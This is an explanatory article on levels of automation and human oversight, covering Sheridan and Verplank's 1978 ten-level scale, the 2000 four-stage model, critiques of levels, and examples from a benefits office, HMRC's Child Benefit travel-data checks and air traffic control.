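# Levels of automation and the human in, on or out of the loop

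## Four things a person can do about an automated decision

Automation means that a machine does all or part of something that a person did or could do. It is usually a matter of degree. An autopilot holds the altitude that a pilot has chosen, while a bank's software may block a card payment before any clerk knows of it. Since 1978 engineers have graded automation in levels, from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything. Writers on policy and law mostly use coarser terms, describing a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The practical question behind both is how much a person can still do about a decision once a machine has a part in it. The answer depends on details that the labels tend to leave out, such as whether a payment stops or continues while the official in charge is away.

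### Control loops and supervisory control

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering, where it means a circuit of measurement and correction. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its parts as sensors that take measurements, a controller that interprets them against a set point, actuators such as valves and motors that carry out the controller's commands, and the signals between them. The actuators change the state of the process, the sensors register the change, and the circuit repeats. Engineers call this return of results to the controller feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the air temperature, switches the heating on when the room is too cold, and keeps measuring, so it soon corrects errors in either direction. TechTarget's *control system*, an entry in a trade dictionary, contrasts the thermostat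 with a washing machine, an open-loop device that runs through the settings someone chose.

A person can be part of a control loop, as a driver is when steering by eye, or can supervise it. Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks, who were working on undersea robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined the second role in 1978 and called it supervisory control. A device with sensors, actuators and a computer decides and acts on its own for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person at a distance monitors it and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. One of their example programs took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it, pulled, and measured the force. If the nut still resisted, the arm let go and turned again. The operator started the routine with a button and could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

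The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with supervising people. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained that a supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn these into detailed actions and send back summaries. They described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. The work can be simple. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

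Decisions about people fit the model of a control loop badly. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's control loop takes in information from sensors and sends instructions to actuators, whereas a decision system draws on many sources and its verdict does not normally return to them. When a computer stops a family's benefit, no sensor detects that the rent went unpaid. The paper concludes that a loop of any kind is a poor metaphor for decision systems. That goes a little far, since news of mistakes does come back through phone calls, appeals and newspapers. But it comes back late, and the people harmed have to send it. It is also lopsided, because families complain when they wrongly lose a payment but not when they wrongly keep one.

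### One suspended payment, four human roles

Suppose a benefits office has a computer system that compares claims with other records each night and proposes suspending payments to households that seem to have moved abroad. It proposes 200 suspensions a day, and one caseworker deals with them. The office could give her any of four roles.

With approval, no payment stops until she says yes. With a veto, each payment stops at five o'clock the next day unless she says no before then. With monitoring, the system suspends payments on its own while she watches. She can open a case or halt the whole process, but nobody asks her about each household. With after-the-fact review, she checks whether suspensions already in force were right, looking at all of them or a sample.

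| Role | What happens if she does nothing? | Can she act before the payment stops? | Does she see every case? | Can she undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The payment continues | Yes | Every proposed suspension | A refusal leaves nothing to undo |
| Veto | The payment stops at the deadline | Yes, until the deadline | Every proposed suspension, if the notices reach her in time | A timely "no" leaves nothing to undo; after that she must reverse a live suspension |
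| Monitoring | The payment stops | Only if she notices in time | Totals, and the cases she chooses to open | She can restart payments and halt further suspensions |
| After-the-fact review | The payment stays stopped | No | All suspensions or a sample | She can restore the money, but not the weeks without it |

The default outcome, meaning what happens to a case if the person does nothing, matters most when the caseworker can't get through every case. Suppose the caseworker reviews only 60 of the 200 proposals. Under approval, the other 140 households keep their money for now, some of them wrongly, whereas under a veto they lose it without anyone having read their files. This difference arises even if the screen, the caseworker and the computer's error rate are identical. Approval and the timed veto are neighbouring steps on the ten-level scale of 1978.

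Requiring a person's approval protects the claimant here because the machine proposes to take something away. When a person must approve a new award, however, the applicant gets nothing until that person acts. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan uses an AI tool to look for errors in food-benefit cases before a caseworker approves them. State officials stress that the caseworker remains responsible for every decision, but they have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. A wrong flag that delays an approval leaves the applicant without food benefits in the meantime.

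A real case in Britain resembles the suspension example. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and it began to match its records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. Officials ran the enquiries, and the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) does not describe the data matching as AI. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it had to rely on temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Some other early checks stayed, but each enquiry still began with an immediate suspension and a letter asking for proof of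 residence, so the payroll check now came after the suspension instead of before it.

The National Audit Office calculated that 54% of the matches HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible claimants, compared with 38% in the expanded scheme. The missing payroll check cannot explain the whole drop. The expanded scheme also searched five years of travel data instead of one, and HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. But the National Audit Office found that dropping the early check made eligible families more likely to lose payments. Residents of Northern Ireland were particularly affected, because someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin and over the land border appeared in the data never to have returned. Of 826 claimants there who received enquiries, 744 were eligible.

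HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It made the payroll check the first step again and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension. That month gives claimants something like a veto, though they can use it only by producing evidence. It also shows that someone other than an official can have the power to stop an automated decision.

Seeing every case can mean seeing only the cases the system flags. A caseworker with approval or a veto sees every suspension the system proposes but none of the households it passed over, so she can catch its false alarms but not its omissions. Nevada's food-benefit software gives possible errors a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely ones, and the score therefore affects which cases a busy worker has time to read. A person who only monitors the system sees even less. Sheridan and Hennessy took it as a basic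 property of supervisory control that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything at once, and so depends on what the system summarises for her. HMRC's performance measures dealt mainly with compliance outcomes and gave the auditors little evidence of how claimants were faring. That evidence came from a surge of telephone calls and press reports.

A monitor must also decide when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes an experiment in which working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers dealt with simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would act only on exceptions. The controllers faced a double bind. Intervening early was hard to justify, because it reduced airspace capacity and the evidence of trouble was still thin, but intervening late meant taking over a situation that might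 already be deteriorating. Automatic alarms did not solve the problem, because designers typically set them to go off too early or too late.

Taking over from an automated system is easier in a benefits office, where staff have days to act, than for a controller who has minutes, but delay still does harm. HMRC's expanded scheme started in August 2025, grew in September, and drew a rising number of calls in October. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, by which time it had opened 23,794. The auditors credit HMRC with changing its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. Although that is quick for a large bureaucracy, it was too slow for the families already under enquiry.

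Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 of some 23,700 closed cases had confirmed the claimant as eligible, and that HMRC had reinstated these awards and backdated the payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of over 8,000 genuine claimants whose payments stopped without warning. Backdating replaced the missed payments but could not undo the effects of the weeks without them, for which some claimants reported sudden loss of income and the strain of proving where they lived. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

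Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, was an earlier and harsher case. Blake reports that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and that when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93% involved no fraud. The review was invaluable for measuring the system's error rate, but it came too late to protect the people accused. After-the-fact review has this weakness wherever the harm happens before the review.

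### In, on and out of the loop

In policy writing, a human is in the loop when the system cannot act without some human action, on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person could intervene, and out of the loop when no person takes part. Approval is clearly "in". A veto and monitoring both count as "on", although the caseworker with a veto is notified about every household and the one who monitors looks at a chart of totals. After-the-fact review has no settled category.

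Other definitions conflict with these. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) tried to define the terms for cars and found that the specialists in their own working group disagreed fundamentally about what "the loop" was. They settled on two tests, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on it. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. In policy, the terms depend on what the system requires or permits the person to do, so a caseworker who approves 200 suspensions a day without reading them is in the loop, although she would be out of it under the driving definition. Other definitions depend on what the human act causes.

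Separating the control loop from the information loop clears up much of the confusion. Someone out of the control loop has no power to act, while someone out of the information loop doesn't know what is going on. Wilson and colleagues note that the everyday phrase "keeping someone in the loop" refers only to information and carries no expectation that the person will do anything. A person can be in one loop without being in the other. A caseworker who receives a full report of each night's suspensions but has no authority to reverse them is only in the information loop. Her colleague who has a stop button, but whose screen shows only a name and a risk score, has control but little information to guide its use. The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is the loss of awareness and skill that makes people slow or wrong when they must take over from automation. Research on it starts with people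 who have left the control loop and studies how well they then keep track of what is going on.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" also refers to people who supply or correct the examples from which a model learns, work that often has no connection with live decisions. Someone who sorted ten thousand old claims into "moved abroad" and "still resident" was in the loop in this sense, even if they changed jobs long before the system suspended its first payment. Wilson and colleagues accept that repeated human correction of a model forms a genuine loop, because the corrections alter the model's next answers, but the purpose is learning, not oversight.

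## The ten-level scale from undersea robots, 1978

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation while studying robots for undersea search and recovery. It appeared in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report that their MIT laboratory wrote under a US Navy contract. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance.

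Human divers could go deeper only at serious risk, and the number of deaths among commercial divers in the North Sea was already alarming. A teleoperator could take the diver's place, but its operator had to see through a camera in cloudy water and work with an arm far clumsier than a hand. The signals were noisy and could be delayed. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so an operator 1.5 kilometres away waits at least two seconds to see the result of a command. People who work with such a delay tend to make a small movement, wait to see what it did, and then make another. A computer on the vehicle can correct the arm much faster because it measures the force locally.

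Full automation was out of reach because many undersea jobs differ each time, and the MIT group wrote that nobody had robots that could do one-off tasks alone, or understood how to build them. Breakdowns at sea were also expensive, which favoured cautious design. The group therefore proposed adding modest help from a computer and leaving at least the planning and the higher-level decisions to the person. Brooks and Sheridan describe the same division in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. In their test system, SUPERMAN, the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. In the nut-and-bolt program, the operator put the gripper on the nut, and the program measured all its later movements from that starting point, so one routine worked for a nut at any angle.

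Designers already had a coarse method for dividing work between people and machines, the list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, which Inagaki (2003) reprints in *Adaptive Automation*. The list credits people with improvisation, pattern recognition and judgement, and machines with speed, repetition and deduction. Designers who followed it gave each function to whichever was better at it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, unlike the list, allowed both to take part in a single decision.

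### The ten levels

Most people who cite the scale use a short list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The table restates that list in plain words and applies it to the benefits office's proposed suspensions.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office | The caseworker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | She finds the doubtful claim and stops the payment herself | Does everything |
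| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists "suspend", "write", "telephone" and "leave alone" | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only "suspend" and "write" | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends suspension | Follows the advice or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The payment stops once she says yes | Approval |
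| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment stops at five o'clock tomorrow unless she says no | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The payment stops and she receives a notice | Notification of every action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The payment stops and she can look it up | Information on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The payment stops and she hears of it only if the software selects the case | Information at the computer's discretion |
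| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The payment stops | None |

At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes, and at level 7 it acts and then tells the human. If nobody responds, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. That change matters more than any other single step to the households whose files nobody reads.

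The scale has no separate level for monitoring or after-the-fact review. A caseworker at level 7 learns of every suspension, but she might have a button that halts the whole process, the authority to reverse single cases, or neither, and the level would still be 7.

Time limits can also mislead about a system's level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) assigns levels to programs in which a person and the software both take the initiative in exploring data. One program groups documents by topic. It proposes merging two groups, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and merges them if the user clicks "accept". The review classes this as action upon human approval, which is right if the groups stay separate when the user doesn't respond. If the software merged them when the time ran out, the user would have a veto instead, even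 with the same screen and time limit. The review found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being level 7.

### What changed between 1978 and 2000

Unlike the short list, the original table set out human and computer functions in separate columns joined by arrows, so a reader could follow a decision back and forth between them. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five verbs, "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells", to either the person or the computer. At level 5, for example, the computer gets the options and selects one, the person approves it, and the computer starts the action. In the short list, the computer is the subject of nearly every line, and the person mainly approves, vetoes or receives information.

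Several levels also changed their meaning. At level 1 in 1978, the person did the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out, which makes sense for a teleoperator because its arm moves only through a computer. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes level 1 the same way. In the later, shorter list, the computer at level 1 gives no help at all. At level 3, the 1978 computer recommended one option, whereas the later one only narrows the options. At level 10, the 1978 computer decided whether the job should be done at all and might tell the person about it, whereas the later one ignores the person. Anyone who reports that a system is "at level 3" therefore needs to say which version they mean.

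Level 6 changed most in substance. In the 1978 table, the computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. In the list of 2000, the person gets "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A real system can fail to meet the 1978 wording, but any deadline satisfies the later one, even half a second. The caseworker who can read only 60 of 200 files before five o'clock has a restricted time to veto all 200 suspensions, so her case meets the 2000 wording but not the 1978 one.

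The new wording predates 2000. Sheridan, who co-wrote the original scale, included the restricted time in a simplified version he published in 1992, which Inagaki reprints. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), which sorts uses of AI by their risk, loosens the level further by not mentioning time. In its version, the computer makes a decision and lets the person veto it before carrying it out. An official who describes a system as level 6 may therefore be promising ample time for a veto, a little time, or an unstated amount.

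Time matters at the lower levels too, although it appears in the scale only at level 6. Inagaki places the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4, because it cannot move the aircraft and only advises the pilots, with a spoken command such as "climb, climb, climb". But the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and they may disregard the advice only when they are sure it is wrong. A caseworker with a day to veto a suspension has more time to think than these pilots, even though her system is two levels higher.

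### From who decides to who is told

Levels 2 to 6 divide the work of finding options, choosing one and starting the action between the person and the computer. From level 7 up, the computer does all of that work. The payment stops at levels 7, 8 and 9 alike, and these levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The lower part of the scale therefore concerns the control loop, and the upper part concerns the information loop.

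In *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019) recorded who performs the functions, who has authority over them and who is responsible for the outcome at each level of the short list. They expected a gradual shift towards the computer in all three, but did not find one. At level 7 the computer has all the authority. At level 8 the person regains a little, because they can ask for information, and at level 9 they lose it again. The person also has more to do at level 8, where they must ask, than at level 7, where the computer informs them without being asked.

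The right to ask about a payment that has already stopped gives little authority, so a defender of the scale could fairly set it aside. The order of the upper levels is still doubtful, because which level keeps a caseworker better informed depends on the volume of work. A caseworker who receives 200 notices a day may stop opening them. She may know more about the cases that went wrong if she receives no notices but looks up a case whenever a family telephones.

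Kaber and Endsley describe a different ten-level scale, which they had devised for work such as air traffic control and manufacturing. It assigns four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the person, the computer or both, and leaves out notification. The levels therefore all concern one subject, but they do not steadily shift work from the person to the computer. At level 6 the person and the computer select an option together, while at level 7 the person selects alone from options that the computer has generated. The person loses one function and gains another, so ranking the two levels required a judgement about which function counts for more. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens avoided that judgement in 2000 by giving each of four stages its own level.

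### Airlines, drilling engineers and the Pentagon

Some of the sharpest criticism of levels came from organisations that had tried to use them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a US working group on flight-deck automation, which reported in 2013 that several airlines had written levels into their policies as a rigid hierarchy. After some experience of training and flying with the levels, these airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist. A modern cockpit has an autopilot, a flight director that displays steering cues, an automatic throttle and a computer that manages the flight plan, and pilots select these independently. One pilot may steer by hand while the automatic throttle controls the engines, and another may set the thrust by hand while the autopilot steers. Neither arrangement is plainly the higher level.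 The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

This is strong evidence against giving a whole cockpit a single level, but weaker evidence against the original scale, because Sheridan and Verplank meant their table to describe one elementary decision and a flight involves many. The division of work also changes during the flight. In Inagaki's account, pilots usually do both the lateral and the vertical navigation at take-off, may hand the vertical part over to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. To describe this in levels, an airline would need a separate level for each function in each phase of the flight.

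Jamieson and Skraaning also report an awkward exchange at a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014. Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that the society's specialists in drilling automation had reviewed two well-known scales over their previous five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson checked that he had understood, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. One workshop proves little about engineering in general, but these people had a practical reason to want the scales to work and had spent several meetings reviewing them.

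The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reached a similar conclusion in 2012. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes its finding that levels of autonomy, "though attractive", had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. The board advised the department to stop debating levels and to consider, among other things, how the work of people and machines changes during a mission. It objected to using levels to measure progress, so that a programme moving from level 4 to level 6 counts as having advanced by two. *Human control of AI systems* notes that the 1978 scale still influences how organisations judge how advanced an artificial agent is.

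### Two axes, or none

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to using a single line. If automation runs from "person" at one end to "computer" at the other, every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. Shneiderman replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. Surgical robots, for example, let a surgeon make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano involve high human control and little automation, and a mousetrap has little of either.

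The two axes can also represent too much human control, whereas a single line tends to present the human end as the safe one. Designers sometimes deliberately take a choice away from people. Pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the aircraft is on the ground, and the door of a self-cleaning oven stays locked while the inside is dangerously hot.

Shneiderman's point holds for whole products, where the person and the machine can control different things. A photographer chooses the subject and the moment while the camera sets the focus. The point is harder to apply to one contested decision. Either the household's payment can stop without the caseworker's consent or it cannot. A better screen may help her use whatever power she has, but it doesn't remove that choice. Shneiderman also reads computer autonomy as the central goal of the 1978 scale.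 Many later readers did treat the top level as the goal, but the MIT group proposed modest computer aid because it thought full autonomy was unavailable. It expected computers to take over some human functions in time and to place greater demands on others.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who worked on robots at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, wanted to do without levels entirely. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had complained that the main methods for designing cooperation between people and machines all relied on levels of autonomy, both to rate the machine and to decide who should do what. The three later objected that the ten-level list describes what the computer does but leaves out the work that remains for the person. They also objected that it gives designers no guidance, since someone who has chosen level 5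 still doesn't know what to put on the screen.

The first objection applies more to the short list than to the original, which had a column for the person. But that column showed only that the person approves, and an approval can take anywhere from a second to an afternoon. The second objection applies to both versions.

Their alternative, interdependence analysis, starts by breaking the job into small parts. For each part, the designer asks who can do it alone, who can do it but not reliably, who needs help, and whether the other party could give that help. The answers show what each party must be able to see, predict and change in the other's work. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich demonstrate the method on a walking robot that must choose its footsteps.

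Suppose the robot has to cross rubble. It can measure the height and slope of each surface better than its operator can, and only the robot can move its legs and keep its balance. The operator, watching through a camera, may recognise a loose block that the robot has classed as solid ground. Each can make up for a weakness in the other, but only if the design allows it. The robot has to display its planned footsteps and its model of the surface before it walks, and the operator has to be able to move one footstep without redoing the whole plan. On the ten-level scale this would probably count as level 5, because the robot proposes a plan and the person approves it, but nothing in level 5 would lead a designer to make the footsteps visible or movable.

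The same questions are useful in the benefits office. The software can compare thousands of travel records overnight, while the caseworker can find out that a claimant flew out of Belfast and came home by road. She can correct the software's mistake only if the screen shows her which missing flight caused the alert. A screen that offers only "approve" and "refuse" is also level 5, but it doesn't give her that information.

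Interdependence analysis is laborious, and its result applies to only one job. A legislator who needs a single rule for thousands of systems cannot analyse each one part by part. Levels are short and easy to compare, and David Kaber, who devised the other ten-level scale with Endsley, has defended them on similar grounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber considers levels handy and the best tool researchers can offer designers, and he is reluctant to discard them before a replacement exists. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts human performance poorly in complex work is not very handy, and that critics may reject a faulty concept without having a better one ready. Their reply is persuasive when an engineer wants to predict how operators will perform. It is weaker when a level is only shorthand for who must act before a decision takes effect, and levels 5 and 6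 serve that purpose well.

Sheridan's claims for the scale were modest. In a 2000 remark quoted by Shneiderman, Sheridan expressed surprise that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". In 1978 the MIT group had described a companion scheme, which sorted the ways a person and a computer can share or trade control. They said it had no quantitative theory behind it but had helped them think about what was desirable. In *Automation*, an undated statement for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan compares modelling people's relation to automation with modelling "management", and thinks it senseless to expect a single model of something so general.

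On this view the scale helped designers think about the possibilities between manual control and full automation, and they were wrong to expect a formula from it. Sheridan went further in one of a set of journal responses to Kaber's defence of levels. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes Sheridan's argument that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and repeated trial and error.

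## The four-stage model and air traffic control, 2000

The ten-level scale covers who chooses an action and who starts it, but software can shape a decision before anyone chooses. To keep two aircraft apart, an air traffic controller must first know where they are and then work out whether their paths will cross. A computer can do both jobs and leave the choice of manoeuvre entirely to her. This arrangement would rate at or near level 1 on the scale, even though almost all her information about the traffic comes from a machine.

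Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages and gave each its own level of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, which roughly follow how a person perceives, understands, chooses a response and acts. A system therefore has a profile of four levels instead of a single number. An air traffic controller's radar and prediction software would rank high on the first two stages and low on the last two. A street lamp on a timer has nearly the opposite profile, since it senses and analyses almost nothing but switches itself on without human approval.

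The model grew out of advice to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by a panel that Wickens chaired, had used three scales of automation. One scale covered both acquiring and analysing information, and the scale for carrying out an action had only two settings, manual or automated. The 2000 article gave acquiring and analysing information separate scales and let the automation of action vary by degrees.

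Profiles are harder to compare than single numbers. If one system automates analysis more and another automates action more, the model alone doesn't settle which is more automated overall. Researchers later ranked profiles by "degree of automation", which counts both higher levels and later stages as more automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that a trade-off model built on this ranking answers some of Kaber's doubts about how useful the concept is in design.

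### What a level means at each stage

At the first stage, the main contrast is between highlighting and filtering. A radar screen can brighten the aircraft that are about to enter the controller's sector and dim the rest, or it can remove the rest. In both designs the software judges which aircraft matter, but the controller can notice an aircraft it has misjudged only if that aircraft is still on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore treat filtering as the higher level of automation.

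Analysis ranges from simple prediction to combining many measurements into one value. The National Research Council gives the example of software that uses the position, heading and speed of two aircraft to compute the time until they meet, then converts that time into a priority score. Each conversion makes the data quicker to use but discards information. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots will meet in two minutes, and so will two that are 30 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots. A controller who sees only the time or the score cannot tell these situations apart, although they may call for different instructions.

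The ten levels apply mainly to the third stage, selecting a decision. Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate them with two systems meant to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. The ground proximity warning in an airliner is at level 4 because it recommends a single manoeuvre, a climb, which the pilot may ignore. They place an automatic ground collision avoidance system, intended for combat aircraft, at level 7. It takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. This is arguably level 6, because a pilot who reacts in time keeps control, but at either level the system acts without waiting for the pilot's consent.

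A pilot has little time to weigh a ground proximity warning, as with collision-avoidance advice. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) classes these warnings as time-critical. They need their own voice message or tone so that the crew understand the danger without looking at any other display.

The fourth stage is the physical or verbal act that carries out the decision. A controller may speak an instruction over the radio, or press one key that sends the computer's suggested wording to the aircraft. Treating action as a separate stage makes it clearer how levels 4 and 5 of the single scale differ. Level 5 amounts to a level 4 decision followed by an automated action. The computer makes the same suggestion at both levels, and the person has the same power to refuse it, but accepting it takes less work at level 5.

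### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers a reasoned way to choose a profile. The designer first separates the stages of the job and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then considers how that profile would affect the people who work with it, and changes any levels that would affect them badly. After that, the designer considers other factors, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors, and may change the levels again. The designer repeats this sequence several times and usually ends with a range of acceptable levels at each stage.

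The human consequences come first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The article concentrates on four, beginning with mental workload. Automation often reduces workload, but a tool that is awkward to set up can increase it at the worst moment. The National Research Council reviewed studies of text messaging between controllers and pilots, which found that typing a long message was considerably more work than saying it.

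Automation can reduce or improve situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People tend to notice fewer changes when someone or something else makes them, so automating decisions puts awareness at risk. Automating the analysis may improve it. For example, a display that projects future flight paths could show a controller a conflict she would otherwise have to imagine.

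Complacency is the failure to check automation that is usually right. People become more complacent when they have other tasks and when the automation rarely fails. Complacency can arise at the early stages too, since someone who learns to trust a highlighted target may stop searching the rest of the screen.

The fourth consequence is the loss of skill through disuse. The National Research Council's panel regarded this as almost certain for most functions a designer might automate, although it said nobody knew how fast controllers' skills decline. It allowed that losing a skill might not make controllers worse at the job overall. If software predicts conflicts, controllers may lose some of their ability to extrapolate flight paths in their heads but get better at resolving conflicts, because they see them sooner.

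#### Reliability, cost and risk

Reliability comes second in the procedure, but the benefits at the first step depend on it. A prediction tool that is often wrong saves no work, because the controller has to check everything it produces. Designers, however, seldom know how reliable a new system is. The National Research Council's panel warned against trusting an overall figure such as .997. Such a figure estimates an average, with large uncertainty when failures are very rare. It also omits events that no analyst foresaw, such as a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger.

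Software is a particular difficulty because a small change in its inputs can produce a completely different result. The panel cites the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. As the aircraft levelled off, its software followed a fixed table of climb speeds calculated from the conditions at the start of the manoeuvre. The crew were simulating an engine failure, but the automation kept operating as though both engines were giving full power. The aircraft pitched up steeply, lost speed and crashed.

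The benefit of adding a human check depends on whether the person and the software fail independently. Suppose software gets one case in ten wrong and a careful reviewer misses one error in ten. If their failures are independent, only one case in a hundred goes wrong. But a reviewer who trusts the software will tend to miss the cases in which it is wrong with high confidence, so more errors get through. The panel made the general point that standard reliability analysis assumes independence, while people adjust their vigilance to the machine or hesitate to question a senior colleague.

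Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. Decisions based on the same analysis can therefore carry different risks. If a benefits office's travel data points to the wrong household in 40% of cases, and wrongly suspending a payment does £600 of harm, the risk of suspension is £240 per case. A mistaken letter asking the same household where it lives might do £5 of harm, a risk of £2. The office could reasonably let the software send the letters but not stop the payments.

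Multiplication treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match, which many people would reject for an aircraft collision. It also requires someone to put a value on the harm, and the office's estimate of the harm from a missed payment may differ greatly from the family's. The formula is most useful for sorting decisions whose products are far apart, such as the letter and the suspension.

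#### Where high automation is acceptable

Low-risk decisions are good candidates for high automation. A controller who had to approve each of hundreds of trivial actions would have less attention for the few that matter. The National Research Council gives the example of handing an aircraft over to the next controller, which has easily predictable consequences. The consequences of an instruction to change course are harder to predict, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may misunderstand it.

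Urgency can justify high automation even when the stakes are high. If a person cannot react in time, a system that has to wait for approval will not act in time either. The automatic ground collision system is an example. The FAA's 2003 human factors design standard, which draws on both the panel's report and the article, has a similar rule that users should be able to override automation unless they have too little time to decide.

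If the designer expects a person to take over when the automation fails, however, high automation of decisions weakens the awareness and skill that person will need. For such systems, Parasuraman and colleagues say the designer must show that the design will not cause complacency or a loss of awareness or skill. Otherwise, the level of automation should be lowered.

The National Research Council's panel had reasoned by comparing the time controllers have to restore safe separation after a failure with the time they need. Automation that lets more aircraft into the same airspace shortens the time available, because the aircraft are closer together. If it also erodes controllers' skill and awareness, it lengthens the time needed. Suppose a team has 60 seconds and needs 20. After automation it might have 40 seconds and need 35. Its margin would shrink from 40 seconds to five, although neither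 change might look alarming alone.

The panel called its curves plausible but hypothetical, and asked for experiments to measure the real values. It added that a safety model based on the median response time can give very different results from one based on the slowest. With a five-second margin, that choice could determine whether the design looks safe.

### The recommended levels for air traffic control

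For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend high automation of the first two stages, provided the tools prove reliable. Computers may collect radar and weather data, combine them, and predict conflicts. At the third stage, low-risk decisions may be highly automated, but for risky ones automation should stop at level 4, where the computer suggests one course of action and the controller can choose another.

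The fourth stage depends on the third. If the computer suggests a single solution, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice. The panel had recommended the same thing in 1998, reasoning that speaking or entering an instruction encourages the controller to review it. A controller who has to say "descend to 9,000 feet" may notice that another aircraft is already there.

The panel had said that its scales were qualitative and not intended as ordinal representations, yet "no higher than level 4" makes sense only if the levels have an order. The limit is still fairly sound, because it depends only on the distinction between a computer that suggests actions and one that carries them out, not on the order of all the levels.

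### Does a manual last step catch errors?

The argument for manual action applied directly to the cockpit. Controllers spoke to pilots over radio channels that up to 25 aircraft might share, and both sides sometimes heard what they expected rather than what was said. Data link would send instructions as text instead. It could also pass a new route straight into the flight management system, the computer that stores the aircraft's route and can steer the aircraft along it. The pilot would read the message and press one button to accept it.

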